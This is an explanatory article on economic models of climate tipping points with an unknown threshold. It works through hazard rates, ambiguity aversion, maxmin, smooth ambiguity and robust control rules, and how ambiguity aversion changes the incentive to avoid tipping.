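# Ambiguity aversion and robust control in models of tipping points

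## What is a planner's problem when the tipping point is unknown?

A tipping point is an irreversible change in how a system behaves that occurs when some quantity crosses a threshold. The change is abrupt even when the activity that causes it is gradual. Fires and grazing can wear a forest down until it no longer regrows and turns into savanna. Nitrates and phosphates washing into a lake can make algae grow explosively, which uses up the oxygen and leaves dead zones. Economists have applied the same idea to financial crises, sovereign debt and, above all, the climate.

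A planner is an imagined decision-maker who sets policy for a whole society to maximize its welfare over time. A planner who knew where the threshold lay would face a fairly simple choice between stopping short of it and crossing it knowingly because stopping would sacrifice too much. When nobody knows, each further step brings some benefit today but might cause tipping, and the planner needs a probability of tipping to weigh the benefit against the risk. That probability may be little better than a guess. Models of ambiguity and robust control are both used to study whether a planner who distrusts the probability should do more to prevent tipping than one who takes it at face value.

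Economists have worked out this problem most fully for global warming. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) starts from DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy joined to a simple climate model. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, investment and abatement (spending to cut emissions). Emissions add to the stock of carbon dioxide in the air, which raises the temperature, and higher temperatures reduce output.

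Lemoine and Traeger add to this a temperature threshold. The planner knows what crossing it would do, but not the temperature at which it lies. Crossing it changes how the climate system behaves, and cooling the planet afterwards does not reverse the change on any timescale that matters for policy. In one version, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide jumps from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C, as might happen if ice sheets retreated quickly or thawing permafrost released its methane. In another, the flow of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere into oceans, soils and forests falls by 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

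### The planning equation

The planner attaches a value to each of two regimes, before and after tipping. V1 is the expected welfare from the next period on if the system has tipped, and V0 is the same thing if it has not. Both continuation values assume that the planner goes on choosing policy well, so the loss from crossing the threshold depends on how well the planner can respond to the new climate, for instance by cutting emissions sharply. Lemoine and Traeger find that stronger warming feedbacks reduce welfare much less if they set in while the stock of carbon dioxide is still low, because the planner can then keep it from rising much further. Once the stock is high, even drastic emission cuts bring it down slowly.

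The link between the two regimes is the hazard rate, h: the probability of tipping in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Write S for the present state of the world (capital, carbon dioxide, temperature, the date), S′ for the state next period, x for the policy, u for the welfare that people enjoy now, and β for the discount factor, a number slightly below one that scales down future welfare. The problem before tipping is then

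V0(S) = max over x of { u(x, S) + β · E[ (1 − h) · V0(S′) + h · V1(S′) ] }

The planner chooses the policy that maximizes present welfare plus discounted future welfare, where future welfare is V0 with probability 1 − h and V1 with probability h. E stands for an average over ordinary random shocks such as warm and cool years. Because the tipped regime is irreversible, Lemoine and Traeger solve for V1 separately first, then substitute it into the equation for V0.

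Policy changes what people consume today, the state S′ in which the world enters the next period, tipped or not, and the hazard h, which depends on how far the temperature rises. Some older models left out part of this. In one line of work on monetary policy, the odds of a regime change are fixed, so a planner can only reduce the resulting loss, which economists call self-insurance. Models of climate catastrophe often let policy lower the probability of a catastrophe, which is self-protection, but took the size of the loss as given.

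### A worked hazard rate

To calculate h, the planner needs a prior, a probability distribution over where the threshold might be. Lemoine and Traeger use a uniform prior, in which every temperature between the highest reached so far and an upper bound is equally likely to be the threshold. Their main upper bound is 4.27°C above the 1900 temperature.

Suppose the world has warmed by 1.50°C without tipping. The threshold is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 2.77 degrees. Warming to 1.52°C covers 0.02 degrees of that range, so the hazard is 0.02/2.77, or about 0.7 per cent. Warming to only 1.51°C would halve it.

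An invented example shows how the planner uses the hazard. Suppose V0 is 100 units of welfare and V1 is 80, ignoring for now that both values shift a little with temperature. The expected future is worth about 99.86 after a step to 1.52°C and about 99.93 after a step to 1.51°C. The slower path is therefore worth taking if it lowers welfare today by less than 0.07 units, before discounting. Although the hazard is small, the planner will give up some welfare to reduce it, only because tipping would lose 20 units.

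If the world reaches 1.52°C and nothing happens, the planner learns that the threshold is not between 1.50 and 1.52°C. The probability assigned to temperatures already passed moves onto those still ahead. The next step of 0.02 degrees therefore has a hazard of 0.02/2.75, slightly higher than the last. At 3°C the same step would carry a hazard of about 1.6 per cent, and at 4°C more than 7 per cent. The hazard rises because the planner has assumed that a threshold exists somewhere below 4.27°C, and each safe step narrows the range where it could be.

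The uniform prior is a less drastic assumption than it sounds. Without any threat of tipping, the best policy in this model lets warming peak at 3.33°C, so a threshold above that makes no difference. For a planner at 1.50°C, the prior puts about 34 per cent of the probability on such thresholds and spreads the rest evenly below 3.33°C.

Because safe temperatures stay safe, the total chance of tipping depends only on the highest temperature the world reaches. Warming from 1.50 to 3.00°C carries a 54 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, whether it takes thirty years or three hundred. Slower warming delays the danger, which has value, but only a lower peak reduces the total chance of tipping. The hazard is zero while the temperature is constant or falling.

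Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, prove a general form of this for someone drawing down a resource whose level also fluctuates at random. The current level of the reserves and the lowest level they have ever reached are enough to describe the situation. While the reserves stay above that minimum, there is no danger of tipping and nothing to learn about the tipping point.

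This reasoning assumes that the change comes promptly once the system crosses the threshold. Décamps and colleagues point to work by Guillouet and Martimort, and by Liski and Salanié, in which the catastrophe comes some time after an unobserved crossing. With such a delay, a year at 1.52°C without a catastrophe is weaker evidence that 1.52°C is safe. The climate has another lag, which Lemoine and Traeger do include. Temperature trails the stock of carbon dioxide, so past emissions can carry the world over a threshold even after the stock has stopped rising.

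### Risk and ambiguity

The equation above treats h as known, like the odds of a die. A planner who does that is ambiguity-neutral. Risk is uncertainty with probabilities that the planner trusts, whereas ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, also called Knightian, deep or model uncertainty.

"Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished uncertainties that people can measure, by deduction or by counting past cases, from those they cannot. Knight did not think the difference would affect how people behave. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that he held that a person facing a one-off uncertain event still forms an estimate and acts on it as on any other probability.

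Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, gave a reason to doubt that. He asked people to imagine two urns, both containing 100 balls, each red or black. The first has an unknown ratio of the two colours, anywhere from no red balls to 100. The second has 50 of each. A person who bets on a colour and draws it wins $100. Most people do not mind whether they bet on red or black from the same urn. But they typically prefer to bet on red from the second urn rather than the first, and they have the same preference when betting on black.

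No set of probabilities fits those choices. Preferring the second urn when betting on red implies a belief that fewer than half the balls in the first urn are red, and preferring it when betting on black implies a belief that fewer than half are black. These beliefs cannot both be true, since every ball is red or black. People who choose this way are responding to something besides how likely they think a win is. This pattern is called ambiguity aversion, which means disliking a gamble more because its probabilities are less trusted. An ambiguity-neutral person would be indifferent between the urns, and a minority of people prefer the unknown one.

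Ellsberg's evidence was informal because he offered hypothetical bets to colleagues and other acquaintances, but Machina and Siniscalchi report that later experiments confirmed the typical choices. Two details in his account are relevant to the planner. People were only somewhat less reluctant to bet on the unknown urn after drawing two balls from it, one red and one black, so a little evidence does not remove ambiguity. The pattern also did not look like a mistake, since many people, including Leonard Savage, who had written the standard axioms of rational choice, kept to their choices after Ellsberg showed them the conflict with those axioms.

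Ellsberg attributed the difference to the amount, type and reliability of a person's information, and to whether the sources agree. Two people may hold the same best estimate but differ greatly in how much they would rely on it. In his account, people typically do not expect the worst, but they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate.

### Why the odds of a threshold are ambiguous

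A climate planner faces both kinds of uncertainty in Ellsberg's urns, where the odds are known in one and unknown in the other. There is a long record of year-to-year temperature swings, and *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger 2011), an earlier version of their analysis, estimates the size of those swings from measurements taken between 1881 and 2010. By the terms of the problem, there is no record of crossed thresholds, since a world that had recently crossed one would already be in the other regime. Abrupt changes are also hard to forecast from the smooth period before them.

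So the prior has to come from judgement. Lemoine and Traeger call threshold distributions "guesstimates rather than objective probabilities". They set their upper bound at 4.27°C so that the expected threshold, seen from 2005, would be 2.5°C, which they considered consistent with the political target of keeping warming below 2°C and with one published assessment of where large-scale disruption becomes a serious danger. Those are sensible grounds, but other bounds would have been sensible too, and they also try values from 3 to 9°C. For the planner at 1.50°C, the hazard of the same 0.02-degree step is 1.3 per cent with the lowest of these bounds, 0.7 per cent with the 4.27°C bound and under 0.3 per cent with the highest.

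Climate science has improved, but Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, still describes many climate tipping points as cases where it is hard to assign prior probabilities at all. Most models of unknown thresholds nonetheless assume the planner knows the threshold's probability distribution, so they treat ambiguity as risk.

### Precaution as a claim that could be false

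The precautionary principle is the usual answer to this problem, and people often use it as a slogan. Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2011), in *When, and how, to be precautious*, restate it in two parts: society should take robust preventive action against worst-case outcomes, and the greater the uncertainty (meaning ambiguity, not risk), the more aggressive that action should be. The second part is the one economists can test in a model, by holding everything else fixed, lowering the planner's trust in the probabilities, and checking whether the best policy involves more prevention. Economists formalize lower trust in more than one way, but the claim is the same under each.

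Testing it requires defining precaution narrowly, as giving up more now to lower the chance of tipping than an ambiguity-neutral planner with the same beliefs would. Under the prior used above, an ambiguity-neutral planner already cuts emissions because of the 0.7 per cent hazard. Some economists call that precaution, as most people would, but the planner is only maximizing expected welfare. Suppose this planner settles on warming of 1.52°C, and a second planner, who has the same uniform prior but less faith in it, stops at 1.51°C. The second planner is taking precaution, measured by the 0.01°C difference. A third planner may also stop at 1.51°C after concluding that the threshold must lie below 3°C. That choice reflects different beliefs, so it is not evidence that the third planner distrusts the prior.

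The condition about beliefs also means that a wider prior cannot represent a planner's distrust of a narrow one, because the planner would trust the wider prior just as fully. Raising the upper bound on the threshold moves probability to temperatures that the world may never reach. This lowers the hazard of each step and so can reduce the optimal carbon tax for an ambiguity-neutral planner. Widening the prior can also have the opposite effect. Lemoine and Traeger cite a pollution model by Brozović and Schlenker in which prevention first rises with the variance of the threshold and then falls.

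Ellsberg's urn experiments don't settle the case for the precautionary principle, because his subjects could avoid odds they distrusted by choosing an urn with known odds. A planner in a warming world has a comparable option only if the temperature can stop rising at once, and the lag between emissions and warming mostly prevents that. Every slower path still carries a hazard whose probability the planner distrusts, and whatever the planner gives up to slow the warming is lost if the system tips anyway.

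## How do economists model distrust of a probability?

For the planner at 1.50°C, the hazard of the next 0.02-degree step is 1.33, 0.72 or 0.27 per cent, depending on whether the upper bound on the threshold is 3, 4.27 or 9°C. An ambiguity-neutral planner who finds the three bounds equally plausible averages the hazards to 0.77 per cent and values the step as if every expert had given that figure, so the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. Economists have developed three main rules under which such disagreement matters: maxmin, smooth ambiguity and robust control.

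### Maxmin: the worst prior in a set

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, described a person who cannot settle on one prior and so keeps a set of them. The person rates each option by the lowest expected utility that it has under any prior in the set:

value of a = min over p in C of E_p[ u(a) ]

Here a is an option, u is utility, C is the set of priors and E_p is the average under prior p. The person picks the option whose lowest average utility across the priors in C is highest, which is why the rule is called "maxmin".

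This explains the choices in Ellsberg's experiment. Suppose someone thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent. At worst, a bet on red wins 30 per cent of the time, and so does a bet on black, because the worst prior for black is the one with the most red. Both bets therefore look worse than a bet on the urn with 50 balls of each colour. The choices don't contradict each other, because the person applies a different prior to each bet.

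Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula by weakening one axiom of expected utility, independence. Under the standard axiom, a person who prefers one option to another keeps that preference when a coin toss mixes each of them with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a sure outcome. They add that a person who is indifferent between two options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Someone might like the mixture more in the case of the unknown urn, because if a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices satisfy these conditions, along with some standard ones, behaves as if applying the minimum formula with some utility function and some set of priors.

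The climate planner who keeps all three bounds in the set acts on the highest hazard, 1.33 per cent. If another expert puts the upper bound at 2°C and the planner adds that prior to the set, the hazard the planner acts on rises to 4 per cent. This happens however little the planner trusts that expert, because the priors in the set carry no weights.

The rule can be less pessimistic than it sounds, because a planner may consider only a small set of priors. Berger and Marinacci (2017), in *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics*, distinguish it from an older criterion by the statistician Abraham Wald, under which the decision-maker looks only at the worst model. The two coincide if the set contains every possible prior. A more general version of the rule also puts some weight on the best prior.

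A more serious difficulty is that the set of probabilities combines the planner's beliefs with their attitude toward ambiguity. A planner with a small set may have good information, or may have little and not mind. If an economist enlarges the set and the planner cuts emissions further, the cause could be a change in belief or in attitude. A test for precaution must tell these apart, and maxmin offers no obvious way to do so. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposes an alternative designed to separate them.

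### Smooth ambiguity: an average with a penalty for spread

Klibanoff and colleagues have the planner put a probability on each model. These probabilities form a second-order prior, a distribution over probability models. The planner works out the expected welfare W of a policy under every model, passes each result through an increasing function f, and averages:

value of a = Σ μ_i · f( W_i(a) )

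Here μ_i is the probability that model i is right. If f is a straight line, this is the ordinary average, and the planner is ambiguity-neutral. If f is concave, so that it flattens as welfare rises, the planner dislikes a policy whose expected welfare varies from model to model. For example, consider two equally likely models. One policy has an expected welfare of 0.8 under the first model and 1.0 under the second, and another policy has 0.9 under both. With the square root as f, the first policy scores 0.947 and the second 0.949, so the planner chooses the policy with the same expected welfare under both models.

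If the function f is concave, the planner is more averse to uncertainty about which model is right than to a gamble with known odds. In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues, someone's best guess is that a particular expert has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed. The person trusts this guess far less than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, and so acts on it more cautiously. Because μ represents the planner's beliefs and f the planner's attitude to ambiguity, an economist can make the planner more ambiguity-averse without changing the beliefs.

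In 2009 the same three economists extended the rule to decisions over many periods, with f applied to continuation values. Leaving out the ordinary random shocks, the planning equation for tipping becomes

V0(S) = max over x of { u(x, S) + β · f⁻¹( Σ μ_i · f( (1 − h_i) · V0(S′) + h_i · V1(S′) ) ) }

where h_i is the hazard rate under model i and f⁻¹, the inverse of f, turns the average back into units of welfare.

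This separation requires the planner to supply the second-order prior, which may be as much of a guess as the hazard. Klibanoff and colleagues derive the prior from bets about which probability is right, but it is hard to see how anyone would settle a bet that the true hazard was 0.72 rather than 1.33 per cent. They reply that verifiable events can be used instead, such as the discovery that one expert was the best informed. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the same rule without such bets. Their decision-maker believes that data could in principle reveal the true model, which is difficult to believe about a hazard that the world faces once.

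### Robust control: one model and a charge for leaving it

Control engineers have long designed systems to work tolerably well when the equations describing them are slightly wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this idea into economics, and Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, present it as a contribution to decision theory. Their planner has a single benchmark model p and suspects that it is wrong, but has no list of rivals. To find a policy that holds up anyway, the planner imagines an adversary who replaces p with a worse model q and pays a charge for the change:

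value of a = min over q of { E_q[ u(a) ] + θ · R(q, p) }

R is relative entropy, a measure of how far q is from p, and θ is the robustness penalty. When θ is high, the adversary distorts the benchmark only slightly, so the planner trusts the benchmark. When θ is low, the planner prepares for models much worse than the benchmark. The adversary is only a mathematical device, and the planner need not believe that q is true.

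Relative entropy measures how quickly evidence would distinguish two models. Suppose that the benchmark chance of an event is 1 per cent and the true chance is 2 per cent. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probability under the true chance and its probability under the benchmark, when observations follow the true chance. Here it is about 0.004, which means it would take roughly 590 independent trials before the evidence typically favoured 2 per cent by ten to one. If the true chance were 6.9 per cent, about 30 trials would be enough. Relative entropy is zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise.

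Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use this to justify the penalty. Even after looking at the data, a sensible person should still worry about models that are hard to tell apart from the benchmark, and the adversary incurs only a small penalty for choosing them. Collecting enough evidence to rule them out would take so long that a planner who discounts the future treats the doubt as permanent. They use the same reasoning to judge how low θ should be.

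### The worst-case hazard

Apply the rule to a gamble in which the system either tips, leaving welfare V1, or does not, leaving V0. The benchmark probability of tipping is h, and the adversary chooses q to minimize

(1 − q) · V0 + q · V1 + θ · [ q · ln(q/h) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − h)) ]

The expression in square brackets is relative entropy for two outcomes. Raising q slightly lowers expected welfare at the rate V0 − V1. It raises the charge at a rate of θ times the logarithm of the new odds divided by the benchmark odds. The adversary stops where the two rates are equal, which gives

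q/(1 − q) = [ h/(1 − h) ] · exp( (V0 − V1)/θ )

The adversary multiplies the odds of tipping by exp((V0 − V1)/θ). The resulting probability, q, is the worst-case probability. A planner who maximized ordinary expected utility using q would choose the robust policy.

With V0 = 1, V1 = 0 and θ = 0.5, the exponent is 2. A benchmark hazard of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these by exp(2), about 7.39, gives odds of 7.39 to 99, which is a probability of 7.39/106.39, or about 6.9 per cent.

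| θ | Odds multiplied by | Worst-case probability | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1 | 1.0% | 0.990 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.969 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 35.5% | 0.893 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 0.460 |

The last column includes the adversary's penalty. At θ = 0.5, expected welfare under the worst-case probability is 0.931, and the penalty adds 0.038.

The worst-case probability depends on the stakes as well as on the evidence. If the loss from tipping were half as large, the exponent would be 1 and the 1 per cent hazard would become 2.7 per cent. If the sudden change were beneficial, the exponent would be negative and the adversary would make the change less likely. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, include both harmful and beneficial changes in one climate model. The planner treats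 bad news about damages as more likely than the benchmark implies and a breakthrough in clean technology as less likely.

The formula cannot represent the fear that the benchmark has missed a danger altogether, because a benchmark hazard of zero stays at zero whatever the value of θ. A robust planner with the uniform prior therefore treats a constant temperature as entirely safe. A planner who has this fear needs a different benchmark.

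In the earlier invented example, where tipping would reduce welfare by 20 units, an ambiguity-neutral planner would give up at most 0.07 units to take the slower path. With θ = 10, which again gives an exponent of 2, a robust planner would give up as much as 0.22 units. The robust planner takes more precaution, but in this simple example policy changes only the hazard.

### How the rules are related

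Smooth ambiguity and robust control look different but overlap. Let M be the average of exp(−V/θ) under the benchmark:

M = (1 − h) · exp(−V0/θ) + h · exp(−V1/θ)

Rearranging the formula for the worst-case odds gives q = h · exp(−V1/θ)/M and 1 − q = (1 − h) · exp(−V0/θ)/M. Put these into the adversary's charge and it becomes −q · V1 − (1 − q) · V0 − θ · ln M. The first two terms cancel against expected welfare, so the robust value of the gamble is

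−θ · ln M

The smooth rule with f(x) = −exp(−x/θ) ranks every policy the same way as the entropy penalty. If the two models are "the system will tip" and "the system will not tip", with probabilities h and 1 − h, the average of f is −M, and applying f⁻¹ to it also gives −θ · ln M. Berger and Marinacci give the general version, in which the adversary distorts the weights on any collection of models. Klibanoff and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion is constant with this exponential f, meaning that adding the same amount to expected welfare under every model leaves choices unchanged. Smooth rules with other concave functions have no equivalent entropy penalty.

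As θ falls towards zero, the exponential f becomes more curved, and the value of a policy approaches its expected welfare under the worst model with positive weight. This limit is maxmin, and Klibanoff and colleagues call it the case of infinite ambiguity aversion. Maxmin also results from a different kind of penalty, one that is zero for every prior inside the set and infinite outside it.

The equivalence holds only if both planners distrust the same thing. With the earlier hazards of 1.33, 0.72 and 0.27 per cent, equal weights, V0 = 1, V1 = 0 and θ = 0.5, a planner who distrusts only the weights shifts some probability towards the most dangerous model, which raises the average hazard from 0.774 to 0.778 per cent. Even infinite distrust of the weights cannot raise it above 1.33 per cent, the highest of the three hazards. A planner who distrusts the average hazard itself, and lets the adversary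 distort the event's probability directly, acts on a hazard of 5.4 per cent.

Barnett and colleagues use two separate penalties. One applies to the weights on 144 climate models that predict different amounts of warming for the same emissions. The other applies to the possibility that the equations, including the rate of sudden events, are wrong in ways that none of the models captures. Berger and Marinacci make the same distinction between ambiguity, where it is unclear which model in a collection is right, and misspecification, where the true model may not be in the collection.

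### Distrust of the drift and distrust of the arrival rate

Many economic models run in continuous time, where a benchmark can be wrong about two main kinds of process, and the entropy penalty affects each differently. A diffusion describes a quantity that moves gradually, with a drift (its average rate of change) and random noise around it. A jump process describes a sudden event with an arrival rate, the continuous-time counterpart of the hazard.

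Anderson and colleagues show that in a diffusion, the adversary shifts the drift but not the noise. For a single quantity, the shift equals the variance of the noise times the welfare lost from one more unit, divided by θ. Suppose a stock of pollution grows by 2 units a year with a variance of 1, each extra unit reduces welfare by 0.1, and θ = 0.5. The planner then prepares for growth of 2.2 units a year. Without noise there would be no shift, because any departure from the predicted path would show at once.

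For a sudden event, the adversary multiplies the arrival rate by exp((V0 − V1)/θ), as in the worked example, so a rate of 1 per cent a year becomes 7.4 per cent a year. The size of the loss matters far more than in a diffusion. Doubling the damage from each unit of pollution would double the shift in drift, from 0.2 to 0.4, but doubling the damage from tipping would square the factor of 7.4, to about 55. An economist who models a catastrophe as a jump will therefore find much stronger effects of distrust than one who models it as a gradual worsening, even with the same θ.

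Azze, D'Auria and Ferrari (2026), in *Robust Ergodic Control of Jump-Diffusion Systems under Drift and Intensity Uncertainty*, combine both kinds of distrust in one problem. A manager keeps a quantity such as a cash balance or an inventory near a target and pays for each adjustment up or down. The balance drifts, fluctuates and sometimes drops suddenly. The manager allows for a limited error in the drift and another in the frequency of the drops. The paper measures these errors by relative entropy but limits them instead of adding a penalty for them to the cost that the manager minimizes, so in effect the manager follows a maxmin rule. The worst case always lies at one of the limits. The manager assumes that drops are as frequent as the limit allows when the balance is low, and as rare as the limit allows when the balance is high enough for a drop to be welcome.

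The best policy is to do nothing while the balance stays within a band and to intervene at its edges. In the numerical examples, distrust of the drift mainly moves the band, while distrust of the frequency of drops mainly widens it. The manager loses more by ignoring both uncertainties when the benchmark drift is upward, and the loss is then especially sensitive to uncertainty about the frequency.

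Unlike the climate planner, the manager can reverse a drop by intervening but cannot make the next one less likely. Azze and colleagues call the wider band more cautious, but it also lets the balance move further before the manager intervenes.

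## How does ambiguity aversion change the incentive to avoid a tipping point?

The manager with a cash balance can only prepare for the next sudden drop, but a climate planner can also make tipping less likely. Tipping points give each extra tonne of carbon dioxide two additional effects. Each tonne raises the probability of tipping, and the harm it does may depend on whether the system tips. In a 2012 paper, Lemoine and Traeger worked out how ambiguity aversion changes the weight of each effect. They later published the analysis in a journal as *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016).

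### One hazard for many possible thresholds

Their planner follows the smooth ambiguity rule, but with a single hazard rate h where the general rule has a list of models, each with its own hazard. For any policy, the planner calculates an effective value of the future:

Veff = f⁻¹[ (1 − h) · f(V0) + h · f(V1) ]

Veff is the sure level of future welfare that the planner considers as good as the gamble between V0 and V1. When f is concave, Veff is lower than expected welfare.

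A single hazard can represent doubt about the hazard because Lemoine and Traeger in effect treat each possible location of the threshold as a separate model. Suppose the planner intends to let the world warm from 1.50 to 1.52°C. If the threshold is at 1.51°C, the system will certainly tip. If it is at 2.40°C, the system cannot tip this year. The hazard is therefore either 1 or 0 under every model, and the planner applies f to either V1 or V0. Under the uniform prior, the models that imply tipping have a total weight of 0.7 per cent and the others 99.3 per cent. Adding up the weighted terms gives the formula above, with h = 0.7 per cent.

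This works only if the location of the threshold alone determines whether the system tips. Décamps and colleagues note that existing models of tipping points generally assume this. Lemoine and Traeger include random weather, but in their model a warm year only increases that year's damage and cannot push the world over the threshold. The planner takes an ordinary average over the weather, outside f, because its probabilities are known from a long record. If a single hot year could tip the system, or if the catastrophe came after a random delay, each location would imply a hazard between 0 and 1, and the planner would need the full list of models again.

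Each possible location of the threshold counts as a separate model, so f applies to all of the uncertainty about where the threshold lies. Ambiguity aversion therefore has a much larger effect than when a planner distrusts only the weights given to three experts.

One could argue that this planner doesn't doubt its beliefs. It has a single uniform prior and dislikes gambles that depend on that prior more than gambles on the weather. Lemoine and Traeger largely accept this reading, since they also describe f as extra risk aversion towards subjective probabilities. The set-up still suits a test of the precautionary principle because the beliefs stay fixed while f varies.

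### The two channels

It is easiest to start with an ambiguity-neutral planner. Let b be the benefit today of one more unit of emissions. Let d0 be the future welfare that this unit destroys if the system does not tip next year, d1 the welfare that it destroys if the system does tip, and k the amount by which it raises the hazard. Expected future welfare is (1 − h) · V0 + h · V1, so one more unit reduces it by

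(1 − h) · d0 + h · d1 + k · (V0 − V1)

The planner keeps emitting until the benefit of the last unit equals this cost, discounted by β. Regrouping the terms gives

b = β · [ d0 + h · (d1 − d0) + k · (V0 − V1) ]

The planner would have to count d0 even if nothing could tip next year. Lemoine and Traeger call h · (d1 − d0) the differential welfare impact, the part of the cost that arises because emissions do a different amount of harm before and after tipping. They call k · (V0 − V1) the marginal hazard effect, the part that comes from raising the probability of tipping. In a model where policy cannot influence the hazard, k is zero, so only the differential welfare impact remains of these two parts.

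In a VoxEU article, other economists similarly split the carbon price under a possible climate catastrophe into ordinary damages, a "risk-averting" part and a "raising-the-stakes" part.

In the earlier invented example, the world has warmed by 1.50°C, V0 is 100 and V1 is 80. Suppose that an extra 0.01°C lowers V0 by 0.05 units and V1 by 0.08, because warming does more damage once the system has tipped. The planner already intends to let warming reach 1.52°C, which carries a hazard of 0.72 per cent, and is considering 1.53°C instead.

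The ordinary damage from the extra warming is 0.05 units. The differential welfare impact is 0.0072 × 0.03, about 0.0002 units, and the marginal hazard effect is 0.0036 × 20, about 0.072 units. The differential welfare impact is tiny because the planner multiplies a difference in harm by a small hazard. The marginal hazard effect is large because each extra hundredth of a degree adds 0.36 percentage points to the hazard, and the planner multiplies that increase by the full 20-unit loss.

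The marginal hazard effect changes as the world warms. With an upper bound of 4.27°C, an extra degree adds hazard at a rate of 36 percentage points at 1.50°C of warming and 79 points at 3°C, because less unexplored range remains. But an extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes less warming when the air already contains a lot of it. In an earlier version of their model, Lemoine and Traeger found that the rising hazard per degree usually outweighs this, so the effect tends to grow over time.

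A tonne emitted today hardly changes next year's hazard, because it does most of its warming in later years. The danger it adds in those years is part of d0, since V0 already includes the chance of tipping in the future. In Lemoine and Traeger's breakdown of the optimal carbon tax, this later danger accounts for most of what tipping points add to the tax, and next year's marginal hazard effect comes second. The later danger works through the same mechanism, because the planner will face a new gamble in every future year, each with its own marginal hazard effect.

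The hazard is zero when the temperature is not rising, so the marginal hazard effect drops from its full value to zero when emissions fall below the level that holds the temperature constant. In a version of the model without a lag, the planner therefore holds the temperature for most of a century at the highest level known to be safe, because going lower is not worth the cost until abatement becomes cheaper. With the lag, the temperature peaks only once the carbon dioxide stock is already falling. Keeping the temperature flat would then require emissions to rise again, which is usually not worthwhile, so the plateau disappears.

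### The ambiguity multiplier

Now let f be concave. The planner maximizes today's welfare plus β · Veff, so the cost of an extra unit of emissions is the fall in Veff. Raising the hazard by k lowers the average inside the brackets by k · [f(V0) − f(V1)]. To turn this back into units of welfare, the planner divides by f′(Veff), the slope of f at the effective value. The marginal hazard effect becomes

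k · [ f(V0) − f(V1) ] / f′(Veff)

Lemoine and Traeger write this as the ambiguity-neutral effect, k · (V0 − V1), times an ambiguity multiplier:

multiplier = [ f(V0) − f(V1) ] / [ (V0 − V1) · f′(Veff) ]

The average slope of f between the two outcomes is (f(V0) − f(V1))/(V0 − V1). The multiplier is this average slope divided by the slope of f at Veff. When the hazard is low, Veff is close to V0, where a concave f is relatively flat, so the multiplier is above 1. When the hazard is high, Veff is close to V1, where f is steep, so the multiplier is below 1.

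The multiplier is easy to calculate for the exponential function f(V) = −exp(−2V)/2, because its slope is exp(−2V) and the slope at Veff is the hazard-weighted average of the slopes at V0 and V1. A planner with this f ranks policies exactly as a robust planner with θ = 0.5 does. Let V0 = 1 and V1 = 0. The slope is 0.135 at V0 and 1 at V1, and f(V0) − f(V1) is (1 − 0.135)/2, or 0.432. At a hazard of 1 per cent, the slope at Veff is 0.99 × 0.135 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.144, so the multiplier is 0.432/0.144 = 3.0. This planner will give up three times as much as an ambiguity-neutral one for the same small cut in the hazard.

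The 2 in the exponent is the coefficient of absolute ambiguity aversion, which measures how sharply f bends relative to its slope. The table shows the multiplier for this coefficient and for a coefficient of 10, which corresponds to θ = 0.1 and a much more ambiguity-averse planner.

| Hazard | Multiplier, coefficient 2 | Multiplier, coefficient 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 96 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 10 |
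| 5% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 34% | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.20 |

With a coefficient of 2, ambiguity aversion strengthens the marginal hazard effect as long as the hazard is below about 34 per cent, and weakens it above that. With a coefficient of 10, the crossing point drops to about 10 per cent. For the exponential f there is an exact formula for this critical hazard:

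critical hazard = 1/(a·L) − 1/(exp(a·L) − 1)

Here a is the coefficient and L is the loss, V0 − V1. The critical hazard depends only on their product, so a larger loss lowers it just as greater aversion does. It approaches 50 per cent as the product approaches zero, and never exceeds that.

More aversion therefore does not always produce a larger multiplier, even where the multiplier is above 1. At a hazard of 1 per cent, the more averse planner in the table has by far the larger multiplier, but above about 4 per cent the less averse planner does. At 5 per cent, the planner with a coefficient of 10 will pay 2 times what an ambiguity-neutral planner would, and the planner with a coefficient of 2 will pay 2.4 times. Lemoine and Traeger attribute this to two opposing effects. A more concave f increases the average slope relative to the slope near V0, which raises the multiplier, but it also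 lowers Veff towards the steep part of the curve, which reduces the multiplier.

For very small hazards, the first of these forces dominates. Lemoine and Traeger show that the multiplier is then roughly 1 plus half the product of the aversion coefficient and the loss, so the increase is proportional to aversion. This approximation is good when the product is small. When the product is 2, it gives a multiplier of 2, but the exact multiplier for a hazard close to zero is 3.2.

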